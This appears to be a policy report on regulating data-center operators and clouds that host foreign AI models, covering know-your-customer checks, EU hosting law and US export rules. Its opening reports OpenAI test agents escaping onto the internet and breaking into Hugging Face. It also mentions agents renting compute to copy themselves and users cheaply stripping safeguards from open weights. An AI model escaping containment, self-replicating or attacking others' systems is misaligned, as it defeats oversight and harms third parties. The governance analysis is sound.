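The victims of a dangerous model may live far from the host state, and protecting the targets might be more effective than giving safety duties to data center operators. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It did not need help from a regulator or the agents' host.

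However, OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents. A hospital or a small utility might not have withstood the attack, and then someone would have had to stop the agents at their source. Even with good defences, there is still some need for a person who can do that.

Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. A new legal power over operators would therefore do little about agents unless operators also had the technical means to stop them. Legislators would most want to know how many of these incidents an operator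 could have stopped, but the figures don't show this.

Perez would give governments emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure level and require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where that is possible.

### Reaching the foreign developer

A state can often regulate a foreign developer that sells in the state's market. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with many paying customers in Europe has good reason to comply.

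A state can also require the developer to keep a representative on its territory. The AI Act already requires foreign model providers to have a representative in the EU, but mainly for paperwork. The text of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU sets a stronger requirement for online intermediaries. An intermediary without an establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there and give it the powers and resources to comply with official decisions. Authorities can hold the representative liable if the company doesn't comply. A legislature could demand the same of model developers.

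The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it everywhere at once, which no single operator can do. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce issued an export-control order that denied all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez describes, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models completely, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

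These powers are strongest in case A, where the developer runs its own closed model on rented machines, but even there the order to Anthropic came from its home state. A host state without that authority has leverage only if the developer values its market, and a developer that rents machines in the Gulf to serve customers in Asia may not value it much. In case C, where the developer is still training the model, there may be no product to withdraw and no local sales to threaten. An operator in the host state is then a much better point of contact.

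Case B is different because even a compliant developer has no control over the copies that other companies run. This would be equally true of Kimi K3 if Moonshot were based in Brussels. The reason to give operators duties in case B is that the weights are public, so a law that limited those duties to foreign open-weight models would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

### What the operator can contribute

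A colocation provider knows its tenants' names and how much power they use, but little else. It could search for dangerous models only by inspecting its tenants' servers, and tenants pay for space partly so that nobody else touches their machines.

The tenant is often an operator itself, though, as Nscale is. A state can place the main duties on such a company and ask the landlord only to identify its tenants and to cut the power on receiving a valid order. This doesn't work if a foreign developer brings its own servers. The landlord is then the only company within the state's reach, and it can only identify the developer and cut the power, which may shut down other tenants too.

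Infrastructure clouds can learn much more about how a model is trained than about how it is used. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a cloud could detect misuse of a finished model from unusually heavy use, such as a long automated search for security flaws in software. In principle it could, but it is uncertain whether such a search would look unusual next to legitimate work. Heavy use becomes a weaker sign of misuse as more companies run agents for hours at a time.

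A managed model service can see users' requests, so it has more information to act on. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service. That finding holds only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None of the twenty was adequate against a serving company backed by a state's resources. A host state can rely on an operator that wants to obey the law, but should expect much less from one that another government controls.

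An operator's financial interests can also weaken its cooperation. Heim and colleagues worry that a cloud provider with close financial ties to a developer could collude with it on false reports, because both gain from fast progress. They had American partnerships in mind, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, but the problem also arises with foreign models. Amazon serves K3 under a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot. The deal gives Amazon someone to ask about the model's faults, but it also makes Amazon less independent, because Amazon would lose income if it found K3 too dangerous to offer.

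### Money, confidentiality and competition

Much of the evidence on cost comes from a dispute over a rule that the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, objected that the department had estimated the cost of a check at $39, while a survey of banks had found costs of $500 to $4,500. It also argued that providers would have to check every customer, since a foreign customer could claim to be American.

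Costs like these could ruin a small web host with thousands of customers. They matter far less under Heim and colleagues' proposal, which covers only customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Even a check that costs $4,500 would add less than 0.05 percent to a $10 million bill.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. ITIF argues that foreign customers don't want the U.S. government to know why and how they use cloud services, since this information may include trade secrets. Billing records alone could reveal when a developer began a large training run and roughly how big it was. The information might also go to a rival government. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when directed. They also report that in 2022 the U.S. government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft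 to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

They suggest two ways to limit the damage. Among allies, the operator could report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some of the information. This might work between the United States and Germany, but not between the United States and China. The other option is confidential computing, in which the chip can prove a chosen fact about a job, such as the amount of computation it took, while hiding the code and data. As of 2024, these methods still needed testing in commercial use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, so improving one will tend to weaken the other.

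Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. The customer in a training run is a company, and data protection law protects companies much less than individuals. A managed model service handles questions that people ask about their health, work or marriages.

Duties could also strengthen the largest cloud providers, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Several of these providers compete with the developers they host. If Google had to verify what a foreign developer was training on its chips, it would have a legal reason to collect information about a rival and could use its enforcement role to cut that rival off. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition because few customers are large enough to be covered. But they suggest rules to keep operators sufficiently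 independent of their customers, similar to the limits some industries place on companies that compete on their own platforms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises a broader concern that central control over computing power could let incumbent AI companies capture the regulator, or that authoritarian governments could abuse that control.

Neither Heim and colleagues nor the two industry submissions quantify the benefit, so whether it exceeds the cost remains a matter of judgment. The answer also depends on how many customers the duties cover. Limiting the duties to the very largest customers keeps costs low but leaves out a customer who rents ten chips to run a copy of K3. A threshold low enough to include that customer would also include many ordinary businesses, and the hosting industry's objections would apply again.

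### Whether the activity would move

ITIF predicted that law-abiding foreign customers would respond to the American rule by choosing cloud providers from other countries. Heim and colleagues also warn that if one country acts alone, high-risk projects may move to places with less scrutiny, and that country would then lose both the business and its view of the projects. Some governments might advertise light rules to attract data centers, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

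Frontier training is fairly hard to move, because few places have tens of thousands of suitable chips on one fast network. It is also hard to hide by splitting it among providers. Suppose the reporting threshold is slightly above the largest runs so far and the next generation of models takes ten times as much computation. Heim and colleagues calculate that a developer would then need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few providers have enough capacity. Still, developers do cross borders for chips, as the Chinese companies training in Southeast Asia have done.

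Serving is much easier to move. A copy of K3 fits on about ten chips, and hosting is widespread. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States alone. If a state's rules drove K3 off local clouds, residents could still use it over the internet from servers abroad, and the state would no longer have a local operator to contact when something went wrong.

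One possible response is to make the rules similar everywhere. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, does this for rules against money laundering, and Heim and colleagues suggest a counterpart for computing power. They also discuss a "club" in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the common rules, much as access to the American banking system already depends on following the Task Force's standards.

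They acknowledge several weaknesses. Most governments want to stop organised crime, but some may think that AI poses little danger and that hosting it would be lucrative. The club also depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in chips, and it could hurt American chipmakers. It would have less influence over serving models, which can be done on weaker hardware, and over chips already installed. Ansari adds that small open-weight models can run on consumer hardware without a cloud operator.

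Many customers would stay, however, because most companies would struggle to run K3 themselves, and a hospital or bank may have to keep its data in the country. Duties on the main clouds would therefore cover a large share of ordinary use even if some hosting moved away. That coverage would help a lot against careless use by many businesses, but much less against a small group planning a biological attack, because such a group has a strong reason to look for a host that doesn't check.

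### Duties for the developer as a company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose focusing regulation mainly on large developers as companies. As an illustration, they suggest rules for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its duties would cover its conduct as a whole, regardless of which models it was training. They might range from disclosing its riskiest activities to something like the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

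They base this view on a criticism of rules that depend on the computation used in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for legislators to understand.

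Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that safety often depends on the developer's conduct rather than on the model itself. A developer may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it may let a foreign power steal a method for training better models. They think frontier AI is more like banking, where a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, than like drugs, which stay much the same after they leave the factory.

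They criticize regulation based on models or uses, not duties for hosts, but their reasoning applies to hosts too. An operator can't observe how a foreign developer vets its staff or whether it ignored a worrying test result. If those are the main sources of danger, even a very diligent operator will miss most of them.

Entity-based regulation requires the company to be within the state's reach, and a host state can't assume this of a foreign developer. The state may not even know how much the developer spends. In cases A and C, the operator's bills show how much the developer pays for at least part of its computing power, so record keeping by operators could support entity-based regulation.

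In case B, the developer's good conduct doesn't protect anyone from what others later do with the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a version of this problem. They accept that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and they have no "very good answer" for the remaining risk. They think strict rules on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such rules would work without close cooperation between states. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

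### The neutral host

EU law has long protected companies that store other people's information. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material its customers store if it doesn't know about the material or acts quickly once it does. Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor what customers store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The Act's preamble names cloud computing as an example of hosting.

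There are good reasons not to hold a host liable for everything its customers do. A liable host would tend to remove anything doubtful, including much that is legal. It would also have to read what its customers store, which few businesses would accept from a cloud provider. On this view, the state should pursue the person who broke the law and involve the host only when there is something specific to remove.

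Even a neutral host's protection has limits. Courts and authorities can still order it to end a particular infringement, and the ban on general monitoring doesn't rule out requiring it to monitor in a specific case. A company doesn't lose its exemption by searching for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith. The exemption also concerns liability for illegal content, and a model that could help someone build a weapon may be legal to store. A duty to identify large customers or keep their billing records is therefore compatible with the exemption, but a duty to scan every customer's storage for dangerous models would be much harder to reconcile with Article 8. Although a later EU law could create an exception, the Court of Justice has also relied on fundamental rights in rejecting general filtering by internet companies.

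Some operators have a stronger claim to neutrality than others. An infrastructure cloud in case A or C stores a customer's software and weights without choosing them, much as the Act assumes. A managed model service in case B picks the model, loads it and sells its answers. The exemption covers information that a customer provides, and it doesn't protect a company whose active role gives it knowledge or control of that information. Amazon would struggle to argue that K3's answers were just information a customer had stored on its machines.

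Van de Kerkhof, in *To Host or Not to Host*, argues that the exemption seems to be widening even though hosts have changed greatly since the EU first adopted it in 2000. Many now run sophisticated content moderation systems and have become key infrastructure for public debate. This criticism fits social networks best. It also fits a model service that already filters prompts and answers, but it applies little to an operator that only rents out space with electricity and cooling.

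The Act's preamble also states that when several intermediaries are involved, orders should generally go to the one with the technical and operational ability to act against the specific item. For K3 on Bedrock, that would be Amazon. For a closed model on rented chips, it would be the developer, and the host state would turn to the cloud provider only if the developer failed to act.

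## Identifying customers

An operator that can't tell what its machines are running can usually find out who is paying for them. Even colocation operators sign leases with their customers. Most proposals for operator duties therefore include a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a procedure that governments first imposed on banks to make money laundering harder.

Identifying customers involves four checks of increasing difficulty. In an identity check, the operator confirms that the customer exists and is who it claims to be. In an ownership check, it traces the people or companies that control the customer. As a third check, it may establish how the customer intends to use the chips. In a continuing review, it repeats these checks when the order grows, the owners change or the machines behave unexpectedly.

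Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia. The operator can confirm the company's registration in minutes from a public register. It may need weeks, and the customer's cooperation, to learn that a Cayman Islands holding company owns the customer and that a developer in Beijing controls the holding company. If the customer says it will use the chips to serve a chatbot, the operator has little evidence beyond that statement. A review three months later might find a steady load on the chips and hardly any internet traffic, which would suggest training instead.

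### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, combined all four checks in a scheme for American companies that rent out AI chips. It would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first roughly the amount used to train a model like GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip hours into operations and watches for customers that reach, say, 50 or 80 percent of the threshold.
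3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its incorporation papers, registered address and lists of directors. It also identifies everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it, and checks the information against official registers.
4. The provider obtains an outline of what the computing power is for and looks into any subletting.
5. It continues to watch for changes, such as a larger order or a pattern of use that looks like training when the customer had described serving.
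6. It keeps records, reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile and cuts off a customer if the government orders it to.

The government would define the high-risk profile. It could include customers that are on US sanctions or export blacklists, have owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, or have money from an unclear source. It could also include customers that request far more computing power than the best current models need.

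The provider could do most of this without looking at a customer's code or data, because it already has the billing records and knows how it networked the chips. Egan and Heim concede that the intended use is hard to verify this way. They also expect a customer to try splitting a large project among several providers. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, though competitors that share such information risk breaking antitrust law. One remedy is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

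Egan and Heim expected few ordinary businesses to face these checks, since most customers would be far below or far above the threshold. That was reasonable for training, but chips also accumulate operations while they serve a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A company that rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would be billed for that much computing in under four months, even if it never trained anything. Egan and Heim left large-scale serving outside the scope of their paper, but a provider can't always distinguish it from training. With a threshold at that level, the scheme would now cover many companies that only run models.

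The scheme mostly concerns who the customer is, but it could also support safety rules. If a government made safe development practices mandatory, the provider could ask for confirmation that a customer follows them before supplying the chips. Egan and Heim also suggest that an AI agent might try to rent computing power for itself, for example to make copies. An identity check could stop the agent if the provider dealt only with genuine legal entities, although an agent using a real company's stolen details might still get through.

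They advised against a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services. A country can't take back a chip after exporting it, but a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time. They would have required a licence only for companies on the US Entity List, an export blacklist, and used the checks to learn whether broader limits were necessary.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

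In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers that train large models. The department proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024.

Under the proposal, every American cloud infrastructure provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number, IP addresses and beneficial owners, and kept the records for two years after the account closed. It would also have had to ensure that foreign companies reselling its services had similar programmes. A provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse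 could have been exempt from the identification rules.

The AI part was narrower. If a provider learned of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it would have had to report the transaction within 15 days. The report would have covered the customer and the training run, including the estimated number of operations and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreign persons or in particular countries.

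This was much broader than Egan and Heim's plan, because the identity check applied no matter how little computing power a customer rented. They had suggested light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for those above the frontier threshold. ITIF and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected mostly to the broad identity check, which would have applied to a customer renting one small server.

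The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. This includes infrastructure clouds but generally excludes managed model services, where the operator chooses the software. The proposal applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a British company renting out its own chips in Indonesia would have had no duties under it.

The department had not issued a final version when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on training, but his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained. The department used export law instead when it next tried to control remote use of chips.

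### The export rule of November 2026

US export law had long controlled the shipment of advanced chips but not the renting of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through a cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not have bought them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the US government largely chose this arrangement and had good reasons for it.

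The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know that the chip is destined for a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to or for a company from certain countries, and if the volume exceeds a set threshold.

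In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and authorities can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. An operator can't, therefore, protect itself by asking no questions. BIS says data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

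The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of Tencent is covered because its ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese citizen's independent company in Singapore is not covered on this test alone, though an operator would have to look closely at who controls it.

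The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. If a data center in Jakarta bought its chips to serve Indonesian banks, it needs a licence to later rent them to a Chinese developer on a large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this is true even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original export. The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server.

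Operators that were providing this much computing power before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. BIS will decide on applications case by case. It is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

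Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are the only use of the chips that needs no licence under this section. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. American companies are exempt from that part if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

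### The threshold in chips

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip can work with several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The newer GB300 performs roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 60,000 and about 200 chips reach the threshold. Those 200 chips draw about 400 kilowatts and could hold about 20 copies of Kimi K3, at ten chips each. The 6,000 GB300s that Nscale is to provide to Tencent in Indonesia come to 360 million TPP, or 30 times the threshold.

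DeepSeek reported that training the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 took about 2.8 million chip hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A customer just below the limit, with 760 such chips, could do this in about five months. At the same efficiency, training a model at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used in California would take more than twelve years. The limit therefore rules out frontier training but still allows a customer to train a capable model by the standards of late 2024, and to serve newer models on a modest scale.

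The figure is low compared with earlier rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, had an exception for small purchases. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the exception allowed each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, but Chinese companies could not use it.

TPP, the export rule's measure, is based on how much computing power a customer can use at once, while Egan and Heim would have counted how much it uses over time. TPP is easier to apply because an operator knows before the work begins how many chips it has assigned to a customer. It also treats training and serving alike, so the operator doesn't have to tell them apart.

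The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's 300 GB300s over three connected buildings. But if the customer rents 100 chips from each of three unconnected operators, none of the operators reaches the threshold. Splitting the chips this way would help little with training, because connecting the sites might make them linked data centers, but it wouldn't prevent the customer from using them to serve a model.

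It is less clear whether a data center must add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies", while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity". If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 30 GB300s in the same building, the operator would need a licence if the threshold applies to their combined computing power, but not if it applies to each start-up separately. Morrison Foerster say companies should raise the method of adding up computing power in their comments.

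### Who the customer is, not what the model does

Whether an operator needs a licence depends on who the customer is, where the chips are and how many the customer uses, not on whether the customer's model is safe. An operator needs a licence to let a Chinese company run even a thoroughly tested model on 300 GB300s in Malaysia, but it could rent far more chips without one to a French company whose model is dangerous and untested. BIS wants to keep computing power from supporting Chinese military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyberattacks. Safety rules also address some of these dangers, but the BIS rule applies according to the customer's nationality.

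A host state learns little about safety from a US export licence. If BIS grants one to a Malaysian operator, the Malaysian government learns that the customer is acceptable to Washington, but not what the model can do.

The rule also leaves a gap within the United States. Nanos, Patel, Sherman and five co-authors (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, none of which happens to chips that stay in Virginia. A customer that needs a licence in Johor may therefore not need one in Virginia. This makes some sense if the aim is control, because American authorities can reach a data center in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor. But no American rule yet requires the provider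 in Virginia to identify the customer as the 2024 proposal would have.

### What the rule may do to Chinese developers

Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule doesn't impose. BIS may grant licences, and customers below the threshold don't need them.

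The same sources expected the rule to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, or training one company's model on the answers of another's. The effects of the rule and of the defenses against distillation will be hard to separate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also combines them and suggests a lag of up to nine months behind competitors.

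The rule affected operators within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The Business Times cites an index showing that the rent for an Nvidia B300, which is closely related to the GB300, fell 7 percent in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, though other factors may have contributed.

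SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train at home and serve their models from abroad. In August, Chinese data center professionals described the opposite pattern, with companies training in Southeast Asia and serving at home. The change would put most of case C beyond the reach of other host states, because a data center in Inner Mongolia will report only to Beijing, whereas a Malaysian or Thai operator could have reported a large training run to its own government. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban would push China to develop its own capacity or find access elsewhere. A licence requirement is milder, but it gives developers a similar incentive.

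### Resellers and shell companies

The customer on the contract is often not the one using the chips. According to a New York Times report recounted in The Business Times, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An identity check by YTL would have identified Speedmatrix, and an ownership check might have found no Chinese connection. YTL could have learned of Alibaba's role only by asking who would use the chips.

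The new rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so access through an intermediary still needs a licence. The landlord's position is harder to judge, but the knowledge standard seems to protect a landlord that asked and received a false answer, provided nothing else should have made it suspicious. The landlord would therefore have to ask its tenant about subletting, as Egan and Heim recommended, to have that protection.

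A different problem is that a buyer may pass chips on to others. Stan reports that US officials suspect this of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. When similar suspicions surfaced in 2025, Nvidia said it had investigated and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. Megaspeed said it complied with US export rules. Both replies predate the latest reports.

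Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, but renting out chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was generally legal until November 2026. If Megaspeed only rented out chips, a perfect customer check would have recorded lawful business. If it illegally shipped chips to China, the company responsible for checking customers was itself breaking the law, and no KYC duty on operators would have exposed it. Someone else would have had to check, such as the chips' seller or an inspector who counts the machines.

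Ownership checks also depend on reliable records. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable company, they sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that sell such companies in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Most of these firms were subject to a legal or international standard that called for identification.

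Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, which opened in January 2024, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, so an operator can no longer count on the register to reveal who is behind an American shell company. Their other suggestion, that a government team investigate some customers directly, still looks practical because so few customers need computing power on this scale.

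### Present checks, and the record of banks

Egan and Heim found no duty on American cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips, and the 2024 proposal never created one. Providers do run some checks for their own reasons. A small customer can typically open an account with an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. An order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team, which wants to know that the customer can pay. American providers must also avoid dealing with people and companies under US sanctions, so they check names against official lists.

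Suppliers sometimes demand more. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). To comply, a provider has to know where its customers come from, but it can still earn 40 percent of its revenue in China. Since January 2026, US rules on chip exports to China itself have also made it a licence condition that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). American officials will find it hard to check whether that company complies.

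Banks have much longer experience with these checks, and their results are not very encouraging. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on complying with rules against financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. Ronald Pol, who studies these rules, estimated in 2020 that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. Figures for criminal money are rough, and Pol's comparison can't count crimes the checks deterred, but a large benefit would still be hard to reconcile with his numbers.

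The history of enforcing bank reporting rules is useful for designing a rule for cloud providers. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing it. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in one day, some customers began dividing their cash among several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Congress eventually made this a crime. Customers of cloud providers could similarly divide their computing among several accounts, though this would work far better for serving a model than for training one.

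Cost is a weaker objection here than in banking, as long as the threshold stays high. Renting 200 B300s at $7.19 an hour each costs about $1 million a month. The most expensive customer check by a bank that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites, at $4,500, would be less than half a percent of the first month's bill. Banks have to screen millions of ordinary people to find a few criminals, while an operator with a high threshold might have a few dozen customers to check and could afford to visit them in person.

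### When there is no foreign customer

In case B, an operator downloads a foreign open-weight model and sells its answers, so the developer isn't a customer. For example, Microsoft's customers for Kimi K3 might include a Dutch hospital and a Texan retailer. However thoroughly Microsoft checked them, it would learn nothing about K3 or its developer, Moonshot.

The export rule mostly doesn't apply here, since the computing power goes to the hospital and the retailer. A revenue-sharing deal might complicate this, because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. A strict official could argue that Amazon runs K3 partly for Moonshot when it shares the income. The more natural reading is that Amazon is selling its own service, but BIS could settle the point after the comment period.

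Checks on the people who use the model would also let the operator tell the police who had asked K3 for help with a weapon. The operator would need to identify small customers as well as large ones, because a dangerous question takes no more computing power than a harmless one. A user who wanted to avoid the check could rent ten B300s for about $1,700 a day and run K3 themselves. Ten B300s fall far below both the export rule's threshold and the one Egan and Heim proposed. The 2024 proposal would have required an American provider to identify such a customer if they were foreign, but not to find out which model they were running.

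## Checking a foreign model before serving it

An operator learns nothing from customer checks about a model it has downloaded itself. A separate duty could require the operator, before offering a foreign model, to review evidence of what dangerous things the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it has security flaws that could harm its users.

In the simplest check, the operator reads what the developer and outside evaluators have published and looks for gaps, which might take a day. For a more thorough check, the operator or a contractor gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and counts how many it completes. Tests of hacking skill need specialists. The operator can also add its own safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack, which has to run for as long as the model does.

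A model's built-in safeguards can be easier for a user to remove than ones the operator adds. The refusals a developer trains into a model are part of its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping them from public weights at a few thousand dollars of computing power. A filter is separate software on the operator's machines, so a customer who only exchanges text with the model cannot remove it.

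The duty matters most in case B, where an operator serves open weights without the developer's involvement. The developer may not have published a safety report that the host state accepts, and the operator is the nearest company that can add a filter or refuse to offer the model. In case A, the developer itself reports on safety, adds filters and decides whether to offer the model, and its landlord or cloud provider could do little more than ask for its documents. In case C, there is no finished model to check.

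### What Microsoft and Amazon do

No law requires the large cloud providers to check the Chinese models in their catalogues, but they do some checking anyway. Microsoft's *Kimi K2.6*, the Foundry catalogue page for one of K3's predecessors, has only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information" under safety evaluations. It gives no information on known limitations or acceptable use either, although it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of American rivals. Microsoft's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the page for an earlier model, also has nothing under safety evaluations. A customer who wanted to do a document check would have to look elsewhere.

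By default, Microsoft runs prompts and answers through classifiers that look for harmful content. As of 2025, the main categories were hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, along with attempts to subvert the model. A request to turn a browser flaw into a working attack fits none of these well. Microsoft also tells customers to evaluate their own systems thoroughly before launch and monitor them afterwards.

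Microsoft also tests some models. It added DeepSeek-R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, nine days after the model's release, and said it had carried out red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and security reviews. In a more recent answer to customers, Microsoft said that the models it sells directly undergo "rigorous model safety and risks assessments". It did not promise this in the same answer for models served through Fireworks AI, such as Kimi K3. It pointed customers who still wanted to measure safety and risk to Foundry's own testing tools.

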